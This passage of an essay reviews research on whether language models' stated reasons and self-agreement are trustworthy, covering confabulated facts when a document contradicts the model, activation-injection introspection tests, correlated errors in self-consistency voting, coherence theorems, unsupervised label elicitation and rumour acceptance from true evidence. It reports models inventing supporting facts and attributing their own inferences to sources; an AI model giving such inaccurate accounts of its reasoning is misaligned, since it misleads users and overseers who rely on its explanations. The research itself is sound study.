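### When a document contradicts the model

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave models a false answer to defend by showing them a document that contained it, without altering their activations. The study used 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. It tested GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the last two each with and without extended reasoning.

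Some models invented facts to support the document. For a question about The Hague, the document placed it in Douglas County, and Llama wrote that there was a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, though no such village exists. It likewise vouched for a platform game called "Load".

An automatic search flagged answers in which a model followed the document but claimed to know the fact independently. The rates ranged from 3.6% for DeepSeek R1 to 15.2% for Llama, with the other six models between 4.2% and 6.2%. These rates are upper bounds, because a manual review found that roughly 40% of the flagged cases were false positives. Correcting for that lowers Llama's rate to about 9%.

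The search behind these percentages relied on phrases such as "I know" and "from my training", so it could miss inventions worded differently. About two thirds of the answers it covered also seem to come from a condition in which the models had been told to use only the document, so they had little reason to claim knowledge of their own. The rate could be higher among answers where the models were not restricted to the document.

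Jeripity Venkata also compared the reasoning a model wrote for opposite answers to the same question, using 71 such pairs from the obscure questions. These pairs scored 0.78 for similarity, compared with 0.82 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.14 for texts about unrelated questions. In two responses about Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician, Claude recalled a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki and taught guitar, yet it went along with the document in one response and rejected it in the other.

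He concludes that the argument mostly displays what the model knows and that monitors should watch its stated confidence instead. The first claim goes too far, because two texts about the same astronomer will naturally share most of their facts, and the decision may depend on a single sentence. In the answer that followed the document, Claude added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, which is the premise it needed. The two prompts also differed, since only one told the model to rely on its own knowledge. Before comparing the texts, he also removed phrases such as "the document says", which a model would use to explain why it relied on one source over the other.

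On obscure questions, models were slightly more confident when they had known the fact beforehand, with a correlation of 0.13.

### A word the model did not choose

In the cases so far, researchers had to infer whether a stated reason was the real one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran an experiment in which he knew the real cause of the reply. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The models typically said, correctly, that the word was an accident.

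Lindsey next tried to make the model accept the word as its own. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He added this pattern to the model's activations at the original sentence, before the reply, and asked again. Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason the word had come to mind.

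He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a later version of the paper, lists the three conditions he compared: no added pattern, the pattern for the matching word, and the pattern for a random other word. Only the matching pattern had the full effect, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the effect. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't work. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and depended on adding the pattern slightly past the middle of the network.

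This means that the model's verdict, "I meant to say that", is based on its earlier activations, which are something like a record of what the model was about to say. Lindsey had falsified that record. The explanation that follows has no such basis, because no train of thought led from the sentence to "bread".

Patients with brain damage or split brains do something similar. Hirstein, in his *Introduction* to a 2009 collection on confabulation, describes a patient whose arm moves when a surgeon stimulates her cortex. When asked why, she claims that she felt like stretching it. In a split-brain patient, the two halves of the brain cannot share information normally. If the patient holds a key in his left hand with his eyes closed, only the right half can feel what it is. The left half controls speech, and he confidently names a pen or a lighter.

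Hirstein thinks confabulation takes two faults. The first leaves a gap in what the patient remembers or perceives. The second is in the processes that should check and reject made-up answers. People with only the first fault usually admit they don't know. By his definition, a person confabulates when she believes and confidently claims something ill-grounded, and should know it is ill-grounded but doesn't. A patient with severe amnesia who says it is Tuesday may be confabulating even if he is right.

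It is hard to say what a model believes or ought to know, so not all of this definition applies to models. The two faults are more useful. In one of Lindsey's examples, the model began to explain the word "bread", recognised that its explanation was bizarre, and backed away from it. In another, the explanation was plausible and the model did not retract it. Both explanations were made up. If these two cases are typical, the model checks its explanations for plausibility rather than truth. Nisbett and Wilson thought people also arrived at their explanations by judging what was plausible.

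A model can even mix true and invented self-description in the same sentence. Lindsey also asked models whether they detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named one about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models and found that the models often detected that something was wrong but could not identify it. The models then named a common, concrete word such as "apple".

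### Whether a rationalisation can be a sound argument

One could reply that it matters little whether a model chose its answer before writing its reasons. An argument is good or bad regardless of why it was written, and a model that picks its answer first may pick correctly and then find an excellent argument for it. Bondy and Carter make the general point in *Well-Founded Belief* that holding a belief for bad reasons does not make it false.

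The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. Everyone believes the client is guilty of all eight, but the lawyer reads in the cards that he is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then finds and understands a complicated argument from the evidence that shows this. But the crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could not convince him, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know that his client was innocent of the eighth murder. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the cards alone determined the belief. Bondy and Carter hold that the belief is plausibly justified but falls short of knowledge.

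None of them doubts that the argument is sound. A jury that followed it would be right to acquit on the eighth charge and would not need to know about the cards. The reply is therefore correct for any argument that readers can check themselves, such as a valid mathematical proof, which is just as good if the model guessed the theorem first.

Checking can be hard. Almost anyone can see that Messi isn't a basketball player, but a reader needs a map to rule out a place called The Hague in Nebraska. She can't check a description of an X-ray she hasn't seen, so in that case it matters a great deal what the description is based on.

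Wrong answers don't always come with visibly bad arguments. In the sample from Cox and colleagues, the judge found that the conclusion followed from the reasoning in 52 of 200 transcripts with wrong answers, or 26%. If we assume that it follows in 95% of transcripts with right answers, the likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 26, or about 3.7, so a valid-looking argument would be moderate evidence that the answer is right. But the judge had been told the correct answer, which makes flaws easier to find, and the researchers had disrupted the models' reasoning. Without that disruption, flaws may be much harder to see. Among the 2,263 answers in which Jeripity Venkata's models followed the document, he confirmed only one whose reasoning pointed the other way, so a reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed would have caught almost none of the false ones.

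People also use stated reasons to predict behavior. If a shopper says she chose a pair of stockings for its knit, we would expect her to choose the same pair after someone moves it to the left, but she probably won't. Likewise, a model's false explanation for a true answer can mislead us about what the model will do next. This matters most when models act, as some did after concluding that the real internet was a simulation, because the stated belief may have caused the action or only served as an excuse for it.

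A rationalisation can also become the real basis for a belief. Bondy and Carter discuss a person who holds a belief for bad reasons, finds good ones when challenged, and from then on holds it for the good ones. This could happen in a model within a single response, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Whether it does seems to depend on the subject. The wrong reasoning changed most answers about anachronisms but only 10% to 38% of those about social rules.

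## Whether agreement among a model's answers shows they are true

A reader who can't check a model's argument can ask the same question again, and getting the same answer ten times out of ten looks like a good sign. Developers routinely do this with a technique called self-consistency. They run the model many times on one question, with some randomness in the choice of each token, and keep the most common answer. Many systems also use the share of runs that gave that answer as a measure of confidence when deciding whether to accept it, pass the question to another model, or give no answer.

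Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, reasoned that a hard problem can be solved in several ways that all reach its one correct answer, whereas errors tend to produce different answers. Detectives reason about witnesses in the same way. If two strangers separately report the same number plate, they probably both saw it, because two people who had misread or invented a plate would be unlikely to report the same one. The argument becomes weaker the more often mistaken witnesses agree.

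### Two answers as two witnesses

Suppose a model answers 60% of a certain kind of question correctly, and somebody asks it 1,000 such questions twice each. Assume for now that each answer's chance of being right doesn't depend on the other answer. Both answers are right on 0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 360 questions and both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 160. On the other 480, one is right and the other wrong, so they disagree.

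Two right answers always match. The value of agreement therefore depends on how often two wrong ones do:

| How the second answer relates to the first | Agreed and right | Agreed and wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong answers coincide one time in ten | 360 | 16 | 360/376 = 0.96 |
| Two wrong answers coincide eight times in ten | 360 | 128 | 360/488 = 0.74 |
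| The second answer copies the first | 600 | 400 | 600/1,000 = 0.60 |

Bayes' rule gives the same figures. After one answer, the odds that it is true are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. If the first answer is true, the chance that a second answer matches it is 0.6. If the first is false, the chance is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 in the top row and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in the middle row. The likelihood ratios are 15 and about 1.9, which raise the odds to 22.5 to 1 and about 2.8 to 1. A copy matches whether the first answer is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

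The copying case is relevant because separate runs of the model can behave exactly like copies, even though no run sees what another wrote. Suppose the model has learned the right answer to 600 of the 1,000 questions and one particular wrong answer to each of the other 400, and always gives the answer it has learned. Its accuracy is still 60%, but its two answers always match, so a match is no evidence that the answer is true.

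More samples would not help on those 400 questions. Under the Condorcet jury theorem (Olsson, 2018, *Bayesian Epistemology*), the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, provided the voters are independent and somewhat reliable. For repeated runs on a single question, "somewhat reliable" has to mean reliable on that question. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely.

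### How often wrong answers coincide

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the coincidence rate directly. The study put 1,171 problems from five benchmarks to eight open models, eight times each, which came to 74,944 answers. For every problem that a model got wrong at least twice, Althoubi calculated a "collision index", the chance that two of its wrong answers, picked at random, are the same:

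C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times the model gave wrong answer a. If a model gets a problem wrong five times, answering 12 three times and 15 twice, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

The main comparison used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a chain of thought. Each model produces both kinds of answer with the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the result. The ranges below cover the two model sizes.

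| Benchmark | Form of answer | Collision index without reasoning | Collision index with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Open | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | Open | 0.16–0.22 | 0.25–0.59 |
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.30–0.38 | 0.49–0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Ten options | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Four options | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |

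The rates of one in ten and eight in ten in the worked example are close to the extremes that Althoubi found. Having fewer possible answers explains only part of the difference. If wrong answers on MMLU-Pro were spread evenly across the nine wrong options, two wrong answers would match one time in nine.

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. Models that reason get fewer problems wrong, and perhaps different kinds of problems, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence is their consistent direction.

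Voting doesn't necessarily work worse for models that reason. On MATH-500, it recovered about a quarter of the accuracy still available whether or not a model reasoned. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Models that reason give fewer wrong answers, though asking again is less likely to expose the ones they do give.

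### What high agreement is worth

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well a model's agreement with itself works as a confidence score. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course put questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times per question, and collected 265,000 answers. The rank correlation between a model's self-agreement and the correctness of its majority answer was positive but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

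GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement raised the chance of a right answer only from 48% to 52%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. High agreement was a stronger sign of a right answer for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was told to reason step by step, raising the chance from 58% to 72%, a ratio of about 1.9.

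Because the participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, Ding repeated part of the comparison with known versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did, though the two were equally accurate. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. According to Althoubi, majority accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 when Ding shuffled them, which suggests that a model may keep choosing B partly because of its place in the list.

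Newer models are more accurate but still repeat their mistakes. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from financial exams and reports. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering its options, and scored how consistent the answers were. Of all wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, the level they describe as standard for accepting an answer. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

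About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent, which sounds worse than it is because about 90% of all answers were. By the study's counts, 94% of the consistent answers were right, compared with 66% of the inconsistent ones and 91% overall. High consistency was only about 1.5 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, while low consistency was over five times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. In this study, disagreement was therefore much stronger evidence that an answer was wrong than agreement was that it was right.

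Asking a second model may not provide a fully independent check. In the same study, the two models were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, 3.54 times as many as the researchers expected if the models' errors were independent. Part of the excess is probably due to some questions being hard for both models.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, investigated why a model's samples agree on wrong answers. Using Ding's data, they estimated which wrong answers a model tended to give on each question, then simulated samples that had the same tendency but were otherwise independent. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. In a separate experiment with five open models, it reproduced practically all of the agreement. So the samples behave much like throws of a loaded die,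 which don't influence one another but often land on the same face. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. At that rate, the probability that an agreed answer is true in the worked example would be 0.79.

### Lewis, BonJour and the worthless witness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1946 passage in which the philosopher C. I. Lewis discusses unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He thought their agreement could make the story highly probable, even if it was improbable to begin with and each report confirmed it only slightly, because "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". He assumed that a false witness picks from a very large number of equally possible stories, so two false witnesses would almost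 never pick the same one. But two of Qwen3's wrong answers to the same MMLU-Pro question coincided about 60% of the time without reasoning and about 76% of the time with it.

Lewis also held that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own. BonJour used the same example in his 1985 book defending coherentism, but argued that the reports need none. He wrote that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. A pure coherentist needs something like this to be true, because it would let beliefs with no support of their own gain support by fitting together.

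Olsson, who also wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, proved in 2002 that BonJour's claim fails on the standard reading of its terms. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two witnesses' reports that A is true. All probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The proof makes two assumptions:

- Conditional independence: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A). Given the truth about A, one report has no bearing on whether the other occurs.
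- No individual credibility: P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A). Neither report alone changes the probability of A.

It follows that P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). By the second assumption, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1. By the first, the ratio for both reports together is the product of the separate ratios, which is also 1. For example, two people who guess at random on a ten-option question will agree one time in ten. When they agree, their answer will be right one time in ten, no more often than a single guess. If each report has some credibility and the witnesses are conditionally independent, the two reports together support A more than either does alone. So Lewis was right that agreement can amplify support only if there is some to start with.

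Michael Huemer published an earlier argument against BonJour in 1997, but he now thinks it was mistaken and rejects both assumptions. Instead of conditional independence, he requires only that, given the first report, the second be more likely if A is true than if A is false: P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not-A). He takes a witness to lack credibility if her report doesn't change the probability of A when the other witness doesn't back it up: P(A | E₁, not-E₂) = P(A). Huemer showed that agreement can raise the probability of A under these definitions, but Olsson points out in his entry that Huemer hasn't shown that it must.

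Huemer's second definition also seems to concede Lewis's point that the first report must already be evidence before anyone has heard the second. The probability of A after the first report alone is a weighted average of its probability if the second witness agrees and its probability if she doesn't. If agreement raises the probability of A and lack of agreement leaves it unchanged, the average is higher than P(A), so the first report alone supports A. Huemer could reply that this support comes entirely from the prospect of agreement. Even so, his definitions don't make repetition evidence when a model always repeats its learned answer, because its second report is certain whether A is true or false.

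### Two impossibility theorems

A coherentist who accepts Lewis's condition cannot fall back on the more modest claim that, given independent witnesses with some credibility, a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. Two theorems show that no measure of coherence makes this claim true.

A measure of coherence here is a formula that uses only the probabilities of the reported claims and of their logical combinations. Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If two witnesses both report A, the measure equals 1/P(A), so agreement on a less probable claim scores higher. Glass and Olsson each independently proposed a measure that divides the same probability by the probability that at least one claim is true, so complete agreement always scores 1. A measure is called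 truth-conducive if a more coherent set of claims is always more probable, given that the witnesses have reported them.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first theorem in 2003. They assume that the reports are conditionally independent and individually credible, and they hold fixed the witnesses' reliability and the prior probability of what they report. They then describe two sets of three claims, one of which is more likely to be true when reliability is low and the other when it is high. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable at some level of reliability.

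Olsson's 2005 theorem needs only two witnesses who both report A. He also assumes conditional independence and individual credibility, but he treats the witnesses' reliability as unknown. Each witness has some initial probability of being reliable, which agreement with the other can raise. Olsson fixes this initial probability but lets the prior probability of A vary. He also requires a coherence measure to be informative, meaning that its score for two agreeing reports depends on the probabilities. He concludes that no coherence measure is both informative and truth-conducive.

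A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a reliable witness reports the truth about A, and an unreliable one asserts A with a probability equal to its prior, regardless of the facts. After two witnesses agree, the probability that A is true is as follows:

| Initial chance that each witness is reliable | If A had a prior of 0.1 | If A had a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
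| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Shogenji's measure gives the first claim a score of 10 and the second 2. That ranking is right for the more reliable witnesses but wrong for the less reliable ones. The reverse ranking would be wrong for the more reliable witnesses. The Glass–Olsson measure avoids both errors only because it gives the two claims the same score.

Huemer objects to assuming conditional independence here too, and he questions whether coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that dropping this second assumption would mean giving up one of the clearest intuitions about coherence, that it depends on what the reports say. Several critics, including Huemer, would instead hold more things fixed when comparing two sets of reports. This reply seems more promising, but holding enough fixed makes coherence truth-conducive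 by definition.

The theorems show only that greater coherence does not always bring greater probability. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, almost all the established measures of coherence gave the right ranking in most cases. The theorems are distinct from the simpler point that added detail can make a story more coherent but less probable. For language models, the theorems' assumptions matter more than their conclusion. The theorems show that coherence can mislead even when witnesses are independent and credible, but when a model has learned a wrong answer to a question, its answers to that question are neither independent nor credible.

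### Labels chosen because they fit together

None of this prevents coherence from being very useful in practice. The best evidence for it comes from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed at Anthropic and elsewhere. The task is to label a set of claims as true or false when nobody supplies any correct labels. ICM looks for the set of labels D with the highest score:

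U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum measures "mutual predictability" by adding up, for each claim xᵢ, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label yᵢ when given all the other claims with their labels. The last term counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be true. The weight α, which starts at 50, sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions.

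There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to claims already labelled.
3. Give it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others.
4. Where the new label causes a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
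5. Keep the changes if U has risen. If it has fallen, keep them only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search recover from a poor start. The search can also correct earlier mistakes because it can return to claims it has already labelled.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct or human labels. The ICM-trained model scored 77.0% at judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems were right, while a model trained on correct labels scored 78.1%. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, were 90.9% and 92.0%. The results seemed so good that the researchers suspected the correct labels had leaked, so they reran the method on a file with those labels removed. One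 of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

A model trained on ICM's labels was 68.0% accurate at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5% for one trained on human labels. Each human training label came from one annotator, while the test's correct answers came from a majority vote of four, so the result shows an advantage only over individual annotators' labels. The gap was larger when the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The ICM-trained model and one trained on correct labels both scored about 80%, while human annotators scored 60%.

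The researchers also used ICM's labels to train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, and then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

Wen and colleagues also report clear failures. They invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used the method to work out which poems were better. It did no better than chance, since nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favours mentioning the sun. Scoring labels only on predictability can also favour a meaningless pattern. Without the rule against contradictions, the search on the helpfulness task almost always ended with the same label on every claim, which makes each label easy to predict from the rest.

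### Which coherent set wins

ICM's success is puzzling because incompatible sets of beliefs can be equally coherent, a problem known as the alternative-systems objection. Wen and colleagues illustrate their method with four claims, which say that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The natural labels are false, true, false, true, but the opposite labels are also logically consistent.

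An earlier method had this problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed to find a model's knowledge by searching its activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. The method trains a probe on pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1, and one should be close to 0. The paper's premise was that truth has this kind of consistency and that few other features in a model do.

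Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of the questions passes this test perfectly. Any such property h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. For example, h could be 1 when the question contains the letter q. A probe can give the "yes" version of each question a probability of h and the "no" version 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0.

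They then showed that this can happen in practice. They added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, and the methods' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to chance. Many of the probes had learned to distinguish the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews perfectly. When they instead inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to detect her opinion. Their theorem shows only that such probes exist, so something other than consistency must determine which one training finds.

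ICM's objective is more selective because it relies on the model's own predictions of each label from the others. Reversed labels about harmlessness follow a pattern, but a model trained on a great deal of human writing assigns that pattern a lower probability. If coherence were all that mattered, starting the search with every label wrong should favour the reversed system. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy fell only moderately.

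*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of methods like ICM. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the whole set, conditioning each answer on the ones before it. ICM instead conditions each label on all the others, so it is closely related but not an exact instance. The more coherent a set is, the fewer bits it takes to describe using the model. Coherence in this sense is relative to a model, and two equally consistent sets can differ enormously in the probability the model gives them.

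Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns learning from some labelled examples plus a penalty on answers that take many bits to describe. The penalty requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over complete sets of answers. They prove that the prior closest to the process that generated the data maximizes a lower bound on accuracy, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available in practice. The theorem covers only worst-case outcomes, and they note that a method with a better lower bound isn't necessarily the best method. For learning without explicit labels, as in ICM, they offer only a conjecture.

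Their own example shows why the most coherent set of answers needn't be the most accurate. A model has to guess which sauce somebody uses on burgers and which on fries. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, which is the more coherent pair, and 0.175 to mustard on the burger with ketchup on the fries. Across all combinations, however, mustard on the burger has a probability of 0.35, as does ketchup on the fries. The mayonnaise pair is therefore more likely to be entirely right, but it gets an average of 0.6 answers right, compared with 0.7 for the other pair.

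Pushing coherence too far can also reduce accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues made a small model's answers to mathematics problems more coherent, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but the best round in each run averaged 46%. That gap exaggerates the loss, because the best of 40 noisy rounds is partly luck. They recommend stopping early, but knowing when to stop requires some way to check the answers.

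They also consider the objection that their method could settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They reply that the pretrained model already contains information from its training data, so most false systems that contradict the data start with much lower coherence. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one system.

I think this reply correctly explains why the method succeeds, but that explanation makes the method a poor example of pure coherentism. People wrote much of the training text in response to the world, and if honesty were more harmful than lying, they would have written about both differently. The labels therefore depend indirectly on the facts, through the text. Pretraining gives each answer some initial credibility, as Lewis required, and ICM amplifies it.

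Pretraining can also favour the wrong set of answers, because the feature a model predicts most easily may not be truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on political statements that could be sorted either by accuracy or by political leaning. Most of the methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The researchers replaced ICM with a procedure that takes less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it, so ICM itself might do better. No method they tested was reliable when another feature stood out more than truth, when nearly all the training examples had the same label, or when some of the questions had no definite answer.

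ICM did very well on common misconceptions, even though one might expect pretraining to favour popular errors. But people have also written a great deal to correct those errors, so the model could have learned the right answers from its training text. That text contains no information about whether a particular patient's wrist is broken, so without the X-ray, even a thousand matching diagnoses add no evidence about the patient.

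## False stories built from true fragments

Models can reach false conclusions even with plenty of evidence, all of it true and about the right event, if they connect the facts in ways that the evidence doesn't support. This differs from describing a missing X-ray, where the model has no evidence about the patient.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this using Twitter posts about six news events: the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, a siege in a Sydney café, the protests in Ferguson, a shooting in Ottawa, the crash of a Germanwings airliner and Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view. The dataset has 4,950 pieces of factual evidence and 1,090 false or unverified rumours.

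For each rumour, one language model arranged factual material into a short feed of posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. The model being tested read the feed without knowing the rumour, then wrote down its main conclusion, its reasons and its confidence. Finally, the researchers showed it the rumour and asked it to answer true or false to whether the feed supported it.

The researchers tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs per rumour. Acceptance averaged 74.4% for the eight proprietary models and 70.3% for the six open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Twelve of the 14 accepted more than 65%. The oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, accepted the most (91.5%), and the newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the least (42.4%). The study doesn't include today's leading models, which may accept even fewer.

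A control experiment shows that the models accepted the rumours mostly because of the feeds. With an empty feed, Qwen2.5-7B classified 0.4% of the rumours as true, Qwen3-8B none and Llama-3.1-8B 5.5%. With the feeds, the figures rose to 57%, 60% and 89%. Replacing the real names in the feeds with invented ones barely changed these figures, so recall of old news alone does not explain the results.

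The rates probably rest on fewer rumours than the paper suggests. The dataset lists 126 rumours for the Putin story, but every GPT model's rate for that story is a multiple of one thirtieth, which fits six rumours with five runs each. The same reasoning for the other events gives a total of 158, which is also the number of rumours Hu and colleagues used in a later experiment after removing duplicates.

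Accepting a rumour also doesn't always mean holding a false belief, because some unverified rumours may be true. A model that thought a rumour fairly likely had no way to say so. The study uses a strict standard, counting a rumour as unsupported if the evidence does not establish it. Concluding from a wet street that it rained can be reasonable, even though the wet street doesn't establish it. To judge whether the models reasoned badly, one has to look at the links they supplied.

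### Who died first

In January 2015, two gunmen killed twelve people in the attack on Charlie Hebdo in Paris. One of the dead was a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, and a rumour spread that he was the first victim. In Hu and colleagues' example, the model read seven posts reporting that the attack had started, that Merabet was outside the building, that the hashtag #JeSuisAhmed was trending and that he had died. The model accepted the rumour, but the attackers had already killed people inside the building, as Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Lying with Truths*, an earlier paper on the same experiments.

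An argument from these posts to the rumour needs three steps:

1. Merabet met the attackers near the start of the attack. The posts come close to saying this.
2. He died in that encounter. The posts report his death but don't say when it happened.
3. Nobody else had died by then. No post says this, and it is false.

The model had to supply the second and third steps, which link events in time. Hu and colleagues think it confused where Merabet appears in the account with where he came in the order of deaths.

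The earlier paper gives two versions of the model's reasons. In one, which also appears in the later paper, the model wrote "Timeline suggests early encounter". That is a fair summary of the first step, but the verdict also relied on the other two steps, which the model didn't mention. In the other version, it wrote that "the timeline of posts indicates Merabet was the first casualty". This treats the supplied links as part of what the posts show, and the verdict uses them as a premise. Neither version mentions the assumption that nobody had died earlier, which a reader would most need to check.

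Models supplied other kinds of link for the other events:

| Event | What the posts reported | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Hostages in a café, and a count of 13 people | Number: all 13 were hostages |
| Ferguson | Police released footage, and coverage turned to the dead man's character | Intent: police were running a smear campaign |
| Ottawa | Religious materials, changed behaviour and a mention of conversion | Identity: the suspect was definitely a convert |
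| Germanwings | A loss of radar contact, and a timestamp of 9:39 UTC | Time: the plane vanished from radar at 9:39 |

In the Putin example, the model rejected a rumour that the Kremlin was about to make a major announcement, because it found no credible evidence of one.

The models' reasons for these conclusions include "Multiple sources indicate 13 hostages" and "Radar records show 9:39 UTC". Both attribute to the sources a connection that the model made. The sources gave a count of 13 people, and the model inferred that they were the hostages. Someone reading only the stated reason would think several people had counted the hostages.

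Hu and colleagues print only one short reason for each of these events and don't count how often such reasons hide a link. The examples also vary in how much the model had to add. The Ottawa posts already mentioned reports of a conversion, so a model that accepted that rumour was relying mostly on the posts.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not help in the two cases tested, both of which used Charlie Hebdo rumours. Acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.9% to 81.7% for a small DeepSeek model. These increases are modest and come from one event, but there is no sign that writing out the reasoning exposed the missing links.

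Further review didn't reliably catch the rumours either. When the researchers took a majority vote of five runs, between 60% and 75% of the rumours still passed, depending on the model family. All five runs had read the same feed, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. A judge model that saw the feed and all five reports accepted between 58% and 70%. However, the judge was a DeepSeek model that had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when tested, so a stronger judge might have caught more.

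### The detective and the twin

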